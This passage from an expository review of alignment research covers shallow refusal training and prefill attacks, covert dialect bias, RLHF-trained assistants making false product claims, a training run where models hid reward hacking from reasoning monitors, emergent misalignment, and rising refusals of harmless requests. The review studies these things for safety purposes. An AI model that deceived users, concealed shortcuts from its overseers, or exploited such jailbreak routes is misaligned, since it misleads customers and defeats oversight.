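A similar pattern appears in how chat models refuse harmful requests, this time along the length of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma-7B, another open model.

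Even a base model can complete a refusal if given the opening words, so safety training could produce nearly all the refusals needed just by making those words more probable.

To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models one token at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position *k* of an answer it is

Dₖ = Σ p(w) ln [p(w)/q(w)],

summed over every possible next token *w*. Here p(w) is the chat model's probability for that token, given the request and the answer so far, and q(w) is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they differ.

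Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer. The chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Twenty tokens later, the chat model splits its probability 0.55 to 0.45 between two words and the base model splits it evenly. The divergence there is about 0.005, more than 200 times smaller.

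Qi and colleagues made this comparison on harmful answers written by another model, so both models were given the same preceding text at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once an answer contained some harmful text, the chat model predicted the rest much as its base model would. Safety training of this kind is fragile because it can fail whenever an answer does not start with the usual opening.

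Training might stop there because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training brings the first factor to zero, the whole answer has zero probability, even if the model would be certain to continue once it had begun. The training data don't correct this. People who write example answers have no reason to start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so it's hardly ever penalised for what it would write next.

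Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add another reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Language models tend to continue in whatever direction a text has already taken, which the researchers call autoregressive consistency. For 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, they measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each successive token of the answers. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

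This affects how much a model learns from each token. In ordinary training on example answers, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95, the push is 0.98 for the first word and 0.05 for the later one. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and DPO. When the later tokens are nearly certain, training mainly changes the early ones.

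However, their proof needs probabilities close to 1, and the ones they measured levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well, and that the measurements support a looser version of the assumption. That seems fair, but at 0.5 a later token still gets half the maximum push, so their explanation probably accounts for only some of the concentration in the first tokens.

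### Training a model to recover, or to decide first

If the problem is that models are never trained on answers that go wrong and then recover, the obvious remedy is to add some to the training data. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer, which abruptly switches to a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, including up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer half the time and starting with the refusal the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it from changing in other ways.

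The divergence from the base model then rose well beyond the first few tokens, and the model became much better at abandoning a harmful answer it had begun. It lost little usefulness. In a standard comparison against an older model, a judge preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This correction came late, after both pretraining and the usual safety training, but it still changed what the model does in the middle of an answer. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found is therefore at least partly due to the choice of training examples.

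Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained in this way recovers well when the harmful text comes at the very start of an answer, as it did in its training examples, but less reliably when it comes later. Training with harmful text at random points in a refusal closed much of that gap. In both cases, the models recovered best from the kind of failure they were trained on.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach. If the first part of a response largely determines the rest, a developer can put something more useful there than an apology. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In the simpler version of the training, a rule rewards the model if its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and it has also written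 a reply.

They tested the method on conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns, where ordinary safety training often fails. These are the average shares of safe replies over five test sets:

| Model | Ordinary version | Asked to assess and decide | Also trained to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |

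The trained models also refused harmless requests more often. On one set of these requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% to 20.4%, and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%.

Ma and colleagues then measured the divergence between the trained model and the same model before training, with both writing assessments. The divergence was now spread over the whole assessment instead of being confined to the first few tokens. It peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. So the training reached further into the output, but by changing the text before the reply. Once the decision was written, the two models continued in much the same way. Even before training, the model always gave a safe reply if the researchers had written "refuse" on the decision line. Ma and colleagues themselves describe their method as repurposing shallow alignment instead of repairing it.

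The decision line mattered more than the assessment before it. Removing the line but keeping the assessment lowered safety on every test set, and on conversations written by human testers it made the model less safe than the undefended one. Removing the assessment lowered safety much less. This result puts to use the effect described in an earlier section, where one-sentence interruptions redirected a model's choice. A late correction of the reply would have little left to fix here, because the training acts on the sentence that determines the reply.

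### Measuring the superficial share

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the benefit of post-training is a matter of style, as it would be under the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model's last step uses a matrix W to turn the final internal state into a score for every possible next token. The researchers took a base model, froze all the layers before this step, and trained only a change to W, so that the model's predictions matched those of the finished chat model as closely as possible. Only the frozen layers relate words to one another, so any improvement has to come from choosing words differently at the end.

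| Test of Llama 2 7B | Base model | Only the last step changed | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics, share correct | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The last step alone reproduced all of the improvement in toxicity and safety, here and in the 13B version. Averaged across the two sizes, it reproduced 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

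In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, at different prices. The base model adds up the three prices, ignores the quantities and gets $203. With the new last step, it works through the purchase in order and correctly gets $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly adds them up to $894. The chat model gets the right total, $694. The change in style supplied the step-by-step layout, and with it most of the solution, but not the correct final addition.

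The hypothesis draws heavily on the finding that a small set of well-chosen example answers can turn a base model into a decent assistant. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on such a set made Llama 2 7B less safe. Its toxicity score rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and its unsafe answers rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Learning a good general style evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests, though refusing may itself be a matter of style.

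These results show that changing the last step would be enough to make Llama 2 safe on these tests, but not that Meta's own training worked that way. In the toxicity studies, DPO spread its changes across all the layers. The tests also consist of direct questions, which a model passes completely by refusing in the first few words. Chen and colleagues found that the new last step matched the chat model almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens and less well after that.

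### What a refusal responds to

A model could refuse a request because it represents the request as wrong, or because training taught it to refuse in response to some narrower cue. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. He found a small set of directions in the activations that separate moral from neutral texts, and another direction that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it accepts.

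The moral directions took shape during pretraining. After 1,000 steps their cosine similarity with the final pretrained version was already 0.869, and it reached 0.999 by the end. The first stage of post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages barely moved them. Throughout, a probe could tell moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy. By contrast, the refusal direction's closest counterpart in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with it, so post-training had largely created it.

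Reblitz-Richardson then tested what the refusals depend on by swapping parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the moral directions shifted the model's moral judgments more, but it shifted refusals no more than swapping a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral directions. In another experiment, he removed the model's refusals completely, and its moral judgments barely changed.

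In this model, post-training drew on little of what the model already represented about right and wrong. It added a separate response to signs of harm. That could be called superficial, but in a different sense from the toxicity case, where training left the neurons that produced toxic text in place. Here it left the moral directions, an existing source of good judgment, mostly unused. The pattern varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals did depend on broad moral content, and in Qwen2.5-7B the sample was too small to tell.

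### Corrections in the last layers

The studies of refusal follow a model across the length of its answer. Researchers can also follow it layer by layer as it produces a single token. If the middle layers favour a wrong answer and the last few reverse it, the old preference is still present and a late computation is masking it.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, searched for this in 17 models. He used 278 pairs of short texts that differ in one detail that reverses the answer. An invented pair would be "The alarm is on" and "The alarm is not on", with the question of whether it is on. At each layer, he converted the internal state into scores for the two answers and computed

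margin = score(yes) − score(no)

for both texts. He then subtracted the second margin from the first, which cancels any general liking for the word "yes". In the alarm example, the result should be positive. Suppose that in a middle layer the margins are 1.0 and 1.6, and in the last layer 4 and −3. The difference goes from −0.6 to 7, so the model leaned the wrong way before it got the answer right. Deng calls this a wrong-dip.

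To check that the dips were real, he moved middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, where they made the model produce the wrong answer. He also switched off the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but the failures were concentrated among items with large dips, as his account predicts. Answers flipped on 11% of items in the third with the largest dips and on none in the third with the smallest.

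Post-training made the dips larger in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, but slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B. All the models gave the right final answers at least 97% of the time, so the difference did not show in their output.

Deng then ran his own training in two versions, one that rewarded only correct final answers and one that also penalised the middle layers for leaning towards wrong answers.

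| Size of the wrong-dip | Before training | Trained on answers only | Also trained on middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |

Both versions answered new questions almost perfectly. But in the Qwen models, training on the answers alone had strengthened the internal lean towards the wrong answer, by a factor of 2.8 in the smaller model. This is a very clear example of surface correction. The third column is just as important, because it comes from the same kind of fine-tuning, at the same late stage, with one more term in the loss.

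Deng also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse a preference, and both learned to give the new answer every time. In Qwen, the old preference remained in the middle layers and the late layers overrode it. In Llama, the middle layers changed, and the model reached the new answer slightly earlier than it had reached the old one. Deng ran this comparison only once for each model, and his tasks are simple questions about negation and who did what to whom, which are very different from toxic text or hiring.

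Late layers can also override a correct answer from a middle layer. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different research group, tested 25 models in *The Wrong Kind of Right* on 2,032 pairs of questions about people whose behaviour is described in the text. In one pair, two friends of a family offer to babysit, and the parents distrust one of them, who has been a bad influence on their children. GPT-5.5 agrees that the parents find this friend untrustworthy when the friend is a man, but when the friend is a transgender woman, it answers no and warns against generalising about gender identity, although the evidence is the same. When models answered the comparison question correctly (here, the one about the man), they got the other question wrong between 4.7% and 18.9% of the time. None of seven human volunteers made this kind of mistake.

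Deng and colleagues examined 30 failures and 30 successes layer by layer in three open models. These came from a version of the test that puts a one-sentence warning against the stereotype before the question, which makes failures more common. A middle layer favoured the correct "yes" but the last layer favoured "no" in 87% of the failures in Llama-3.1-8B, 97% in Gemma-3-27B and 50% in Mistral-7B, and in none of the successes.

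These figures come from converting middle-layer states directly into word scores, and *Wrong Before Right* gives a reason to be careful with that method. For Llama-3-8B, this method put the wrong-dip at 0.72, while moving the states into a neutral prompt put it at 0.023. Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence by switching off ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. This restored the correct answer in 83% of Llama's failures and 80% of Mistral's, while nearly all the answers that had been right stayed right. In Gemma, it restored the correct answer in only 17% of failures, so the cause there must lie mostly elsewhere.

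Post-training seems partly responsible. The failure rate rose from 1.3% in the base version of Llama to 6.2% in the chat version, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma. It fell in Mistral, but that comparison is weak evidence because the base model answered "no" to most questions regardless of the evidence. The correction in these cases is superficial, but unusually, it covers up a correct reading of the text, and the model would have done better without it.

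### Small changes and surviving tendencies

Several of these findings show how large a change was or where it took place, but not whether the old tendency survived. Even a small change can remove a tendency completely. Old and new weights with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can produce very different behaviour, since thousands of small changes can add up, as they did in GPT-2. The tiny shifts that Yang and colleagues measured therefore don't show that the old tendency survived, and neither does Chen and colleagues' demonstration that a new last step is enough.

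To show persistence, a study has to find that the old behaviour returns or that an old internal state still influences the output. GPT-2's toxicity returned without new toxic training. Llama 2's chat model still predicted the later parts of a harmful answer much as its base model did. In the Qwen models, the middle-layer states could still produce the wrong answer after training had made the final answers perfect. Ulurmak and Kurban were right to limit such claims to particular models and methods, since Llama-3-8B did not behave like Qwen in the same tests.

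GPT-2 retained the ability to write toxic text, which falls short of a commitment. The preference in Qwen's middle layers comes closer to one, because it favoured a particular answer and training on the output did not remove it.

The same experiments also show that training after pretraining can change more than the wording of an answer. Recovery training changed how a chat model continues an answer that has already gone wrong. A penalty on the middle layers cut the wrong-dip by about two-thirds, and in Llama-3-8B the middle layers changed without such a penalty. What changed depended on the examples, what the loss penalised and the model. However, none of these experiments used several different tests to check that a harmful preference learned in pretraining was gone.

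## Rewards that change what a model says about race, products and its own shortcuts

When training rewards or penalizes what a model says, researchers must also measure something the training didn't score to tell whether anything else changed. In the experiments on toxicity and refusal, they mostly measured the model's internals. They can also measure its other outputs, such as its judgment of a person whose race isn't mentioned, its answer to a multiple-choice question, or the solution it submits.

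### Stereotypes with and without a named race

In a matched-guise experiment, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same task in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, using written texts instead of recordings. The texts were in either African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, or standardised American English. One AAE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".

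The researchers put each text into a prompt about the speaker's character and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of texts, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ ln [ p(x | AAE text) / p(x | standard text) ].

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective with AAE. Suppose that in one pair a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.03 after the AAE text and 0.02 after the standard text, and in a second pair it gives 0.02 after both. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.41 and 0, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.2. The prompt contains no mention of race, and the texts in each matched pair mean the same, so the difference has to come from the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues got much the same results with unmatched texts, which are closer to real life because people who speak differently often talk about different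 things.

They called these associations covert stereotypes. For the overt ones, they asked the models directly about African Americans. These are the five strongest associations for four of the models:

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Judging a speaker of AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
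| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives come from studies in which psychologists asked Americans about racial stereotypes in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The answers became more positive over that period. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than even the 1933 answers, while the overt stereotypes of every model in the table except GPT-2 were more positive than the 2012 answers.

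The covert stereotypes also affected the models' decisions. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to match speakers with occupations, they assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of AAE. In invented murder trials, the models chose the death penalty more often for a defendant whose statement was in AAE.

Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a bias against bad grammar nor a bias against dialects in general accounted for the results. Each feature of AAE they examined, such as "finna" for the near future or "ain't" as a general negation, evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

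### What human feedback contributed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the table that OpenAI trained with human feedback, have the widest gaps between the columns. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes were far more favourable, but its covert ones were no better. The researchers conclude that human feedback teaches models to "superficially conceal the racism that they maintain on a deeper level".

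That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two models differ in more than human feedback. OpenAI released them about two years apart, and GPT-3.5 also learned from newer text, more computer code and human-written example answers. Any of these could have improved what the model said about African Americans. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of the same base model, give only one of them human feedback, and run the dialect test on both.

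Human feedback may have widened the gap between what models say about African Americans and how they respond to AAE, but it can't be the only cause. The older models RoBERTa and T5 never received human feedback, yet they too described African Americans favourably when asked and associated AAE with the same five insults as GPT-2. Ordinary pretraining can therefore produce such a gap. Most of what people now write about African Americans as a group is presumably more polite than how they react to the dialect, and a model that imitates both will reproduce the difference.

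The word "conceal" is also a problem because it suggests that one prejudice lies behind both kinds of answer and that training hid it in one of them. Hofmann and colleagues also describe dialect prejudice as a fundamentally different kind of bias from overt prejudice. If so, feedback may have removed much of the overt prejudice and left the covert one unchanged, because raters probably saw few answers in which dialect was the only clue to race. In that case, the covert prejudice hasn't resisted correction, since nobody tried to correct it, and it doesn't yet count as a commitment in the strict sense. One way to test whether the two are separate would be to steer a model so that its overt answers become hostile again and see whether its judgments of AAE speakers also get worse.

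On either account, relying on the polite answers is a mistake. In the hiring example, a model might speak warmly of older workers whenever an employer asks about them and still score Ruth lower because of the year she left school.

### Newer models and stated identity

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two newer models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, which are small but have open weights. They asked both models to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

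Haq and Saldías varied how the user asked. In some versions the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In others the user stated no identity but wrote the request in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The requests produced more than 24,000 answers. For each condition, they measured how often the models refused, how close the answers were in meaning to the original Wikipedia sentence, and how negatively the answers portrayed their subjects.

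When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their answers differed more from the reference text. When he wrote in AAE instead, refusals dropped almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the reference text than answers to standard English, but they were also more negative, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safety training).

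Unlike the matched-guise experiment, this study didn't measure how models judged the speaker, and a harsher sentence about anarchism isn't evidence of contempt for the person who requested it. So the study can't show whether newer models still associate AAE with laziness. It does support the narrower point that safety training responded to the stated identity and hardly at all to the dialect. This fits the last section's finding that refusals can depend on a small part of what a model represents about a request.

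The wording may also have mattered. The AAE version opened with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", whereas the plain control didn't ask for help. Haq and Saldías wrote these requests with help from a language model and checked them against descriptions of the dialect, but didn't recruit native speakers. Some of the effect could come from the casual tone, and a version in informal standard English would have shown whether it did.

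Their review of earlier research includes a test that doesn't rely on dialect. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed little bias on standard questionnaires and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes, yet showed implicit bias in every category tested, most severely on race. Larger models tended to show more implicit bias than smaller ones.

Haq and Saldías also point to a reason more feedback might not help. Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often scored them lower than comparable texts in standard English. A model that learns from such scores could become less tolerant of how some Black people write, even as it becomes politer about Black people.

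Earlier intervention has gone wrong here too. According to research by Deas and colleagues that Haq and Saldías cite, the automatic filters that remove toxic or low-quality text before pretraining also remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. The filters fail because they rely on crude signs of quality and toxicity, and so wrongly flag the dialect. Lateness isn't the cause, since they act before the model has learned anything.

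### A shopping assistant trained to please

The reward in the dialect research encouraged good behavior but missed part of the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward that encouraged bad behavior.

The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as saying things without caring whether they are true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

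The experiments take place in a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. A user wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and can see only the prices of three items. The assistant has a table of their features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of the table, in which the cheapest item has the feature, lacks it or has no information listed about it. They varied the cheapest item because a user would be happiest to hear that it has the feature, so the assistant has most to gain from a false claim about it.

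They compared Llama-3-8B with a copy that RLHF had trained for immediate user satisfaction. A separate language model read each answer and recorded whether the assistant said that the item had the feature, said that it didn't, or left the matter open. These are the shares of answers that claimed the item had it:

| What the assistant's table says | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
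| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table lacked the relevant information, the share of answers that acknowledged this fell from 62.3% to 9.7% after training. With the three situations weighted equally, the assistant's claims matched its table 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. Yet more than 80% of its answers received users' highest rating after training, which Liang and colleagues report as an increase of 48%.

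The odds of a positive claim rose most, about 21-fold, when the table had no information about the feature. They rose about 16-fold when the table listed the feature as absent. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so an explicit "no" reduced the increase slightly.

### The Bullshit Index

These figures compare the assistant's claims with the table. To compare them with what the model itself treats as true, Liang and colleagues created the Bullshit Index. It uses two numbers for each statement: *p*, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

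BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q)).

μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, *q* is the share of statements the model claims are true, and *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A model that consistently lies also scores near 0, because its *r* is close to −1 and the formula ignores the sign.

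Take four made-up products and the question of whether each has the feature:

| Product | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that it has the feature | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Claim before training | yes | yes | no | no |
| Claim after training | yes | yes | yes | no |

The standard deviation of the four beliefs is 0.316. Before training, beliefs average 0.8 for the yes answers and 0.2 for the no answers, and *q* is 0.5. This gives r = (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5 = 0.95, so the index is 0.05. After training, the averages are 0.633 and 0.1, and *q* is 0.75. This gives r = (0.533 / 0.316) × 0.433 = 0.73, so changing one answer raised the index by 0.22, to 0.27.

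In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing indifference to the truth. The made-up example suggests a slightly different reading. After training, the assistant still says yes to the products it believes in most and no to the one it believes in least, but it needs less belief to say yes. The index rises both in this case and when a model answers at random, so we can't tell from a higher index alone which has happened.

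The real assistant seems to have changed partly in this way. Its positive claims became more frequent mainly where its belief was low, and they were still most frequent when the item had the feature (97.8%), less frequent when the table had no information about it (84.5%) and least frequent when the item lacked it (67.9%). Cramér's V measures how strongly the claims depend on the table, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. It fell by more than half, from 0.575 to 0.269, but would have fallen to 0 if the assistant had become truly indifferent.

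### What the model believed

Liang and colleagues measured belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and taking the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. By this measure, the model had mostly stopped reporting differences it could still recognize, and had not become much more confused about the products.

The measurement therefore compares two outputs, a chat with a customer and a reply to a quiz question, rather than anything inside the model. It treats the quiz reply as the honest one, which is somewhat justified because the quiz doesn't reward the model for pleasing anybody. But the training consisted of conversations with shoppers, and its effects may not have carried over to multiple-choice questions. The same problem arose with the model that had learned a false law of gravity. A probe trained on the activations during the sales conversation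 would give better evidence that the correct answer was present while the assistant was saying something else.

This gap is also the reverse of the one in the argument about late correction, which concerns good statements with a bad tendency behind them. The assistant made bad statements despite having fairly good information. The fault lay in the reward, which was based on satisfaction at the end of the conversation, when shoppers are happiest if they have been told that the cheapest item has the feature they want. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can separate what a model states from what it otherwise treats as true, but it is not evidence that the feedback came too late.

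If anything, the feedback came too early, because the evaluators gave their ratings before anyone could have unpacked the product. Several of the same researchers had already proposed a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which evaluators rate an answer only after seeing a simulation of what follows the conversation. These later ratings contain information that earlier ones can't.

A change confined to what a model says can still do customers plenty of harm. Liang and colleagues estimated how much various kinds of misleading language reduced the value people got from their purchases. The most damaging kind after training was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. The estimated loss from paltering nearly doubled with training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from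 unsupported claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

Paltering also rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. These counts are less reliable than the rates of false claims, which Liang and colleagues could check against a table. The paltering counts depend on a language model's judgment of what is misleading, and human judges barely agreed with one another on that, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched the majority of the human judges 70% to 90% of the time.

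Instructions can pull a model's statements away from the evidence without any reward or further training. In another test, Liang and colleagues told existing assistants to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, and GPT-4o-mini's unverified claims rose by 26.1%. Asking models to reason before answering didn't reliably make them more truthful, and it led GPT-4o-mini to produce more empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements).

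### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A reward can also distort what a model says in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to write a program might read the tests and write code that prints the expected results without solving the problem.

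Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and already existed, and Google didn't use it for any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

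To understand how a penalty on shortcuts can produce silence, imagine a task on which an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes the tests. A pass earns 1 point. If the grader notices a shortcut, the answer earns nothing. These are the average scores under three kinds of grader:

| The model's approach | Grader sees only the test result | Grader also reads the reasoning | Grader can spot shortcuts in the solution |
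|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first grader encourages shortcuts but gives the model no reason to keep quiet about them. The second makes taking a shortcut without mentioning it the best choice, and only the third makes honest work the best choice. The numbers are invented, but the first two columns fit what Google observed. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions when the reasoning was visible.

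All three graders give their scores after the model has finished. They differ in what they can see, and this difference alone determines whether the model learns to work honestly or to keep quiet about its shortcuts.

### Counting the shortcuts

If the 61% drop can be combined with the share of silent shortcuts, the penalty cut the model's total shortcuts nearly in half, and the accident looks like a partial success. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned 88.8 and did not mention 11.2. A 61% fall in the mentioned ones would leave about 35. These would make up 63.6% of the new total, which would then be about 54.

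The calculation is wrong because the 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, and a model can use many of those words or only a few to describe one shortcut. A model that used to write a paragraph about its shortcut and now writes half a sentence uses far fewer of them but still mentions the shortcut.

The 26% increase is a better guide to the total, though it isn't a count of shortcuts either. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the suspicious features, 100 would have become 126, of which the model would have mentioned about 80 and not mentioned about 46. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only about a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have become four times as common.

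The number of silent shortcuts very likely grew, even if neither assumption holds. Their share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so their number must have grown unless the total fell by more than 69%. A fall that large is very unlikely, since suspicious features were increasing.

It's less clear whether the penalty made the model take more shortcuts. Models often get better at exploiting a flawed score as training goes on, and this one might have done so without a penalty on its reasoning. The comparison between the two runs covers only what the model wrote about hacking, so it can't show how much hacking the penalty caused or prevented.

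The model's decreasing mention of its shortcuts is a problem in itself for anyone who monitors it by reading its reasoning. A reader who missed nothing could have learned of 89% of the shortcuts at the start of the run, but only 64% at the end. The reasoning left out one shortcut in nine even before the penalty had any effect, and the tool-call experiments showed that reasoning need not contain the real grounds for a choice. Most shortcuts were still visible after training, so the penalty had weakened this kind of monitoring without making it useless.

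How easily a penalty has this effect may depend on how well the model can control what it writes while it reasons. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model current in October 2026. A model with that much control could presumably learn more quickly to leave things out, though Google's small run doesn't test this.

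Of the cases so far, this comes closest to what critics of late oversight have in mind. The developers wanted to discourage a behaviour but penalised descriptions of it, and the descriptions became rarer while the behaviour apparently did not. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy preserves the evidence of shortcuts but doesn't reduce them. A grader can discourage shortcuts only if it can recognise them in the finished work.

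## Retraining a misaligned model on good conversations

Researchers can test whether retraining removes a bad disposition by first training a model to have it. They then know which data caused the disposition, and so which prompts are most likely to reveal any of it that remains after retraining.

### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad examples to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned when it acts against the interests of the people it should serve.

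*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad misbehaviour did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives users unsafe code without a warning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a possible internal source of the misalignment. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate directions. One direction that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this direction produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from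 it suppressed them. Wang and colleagues call the direction a "toxic persona" and suggest that the pretraining data contained many such characters and that training on bad examples makes this one more active.

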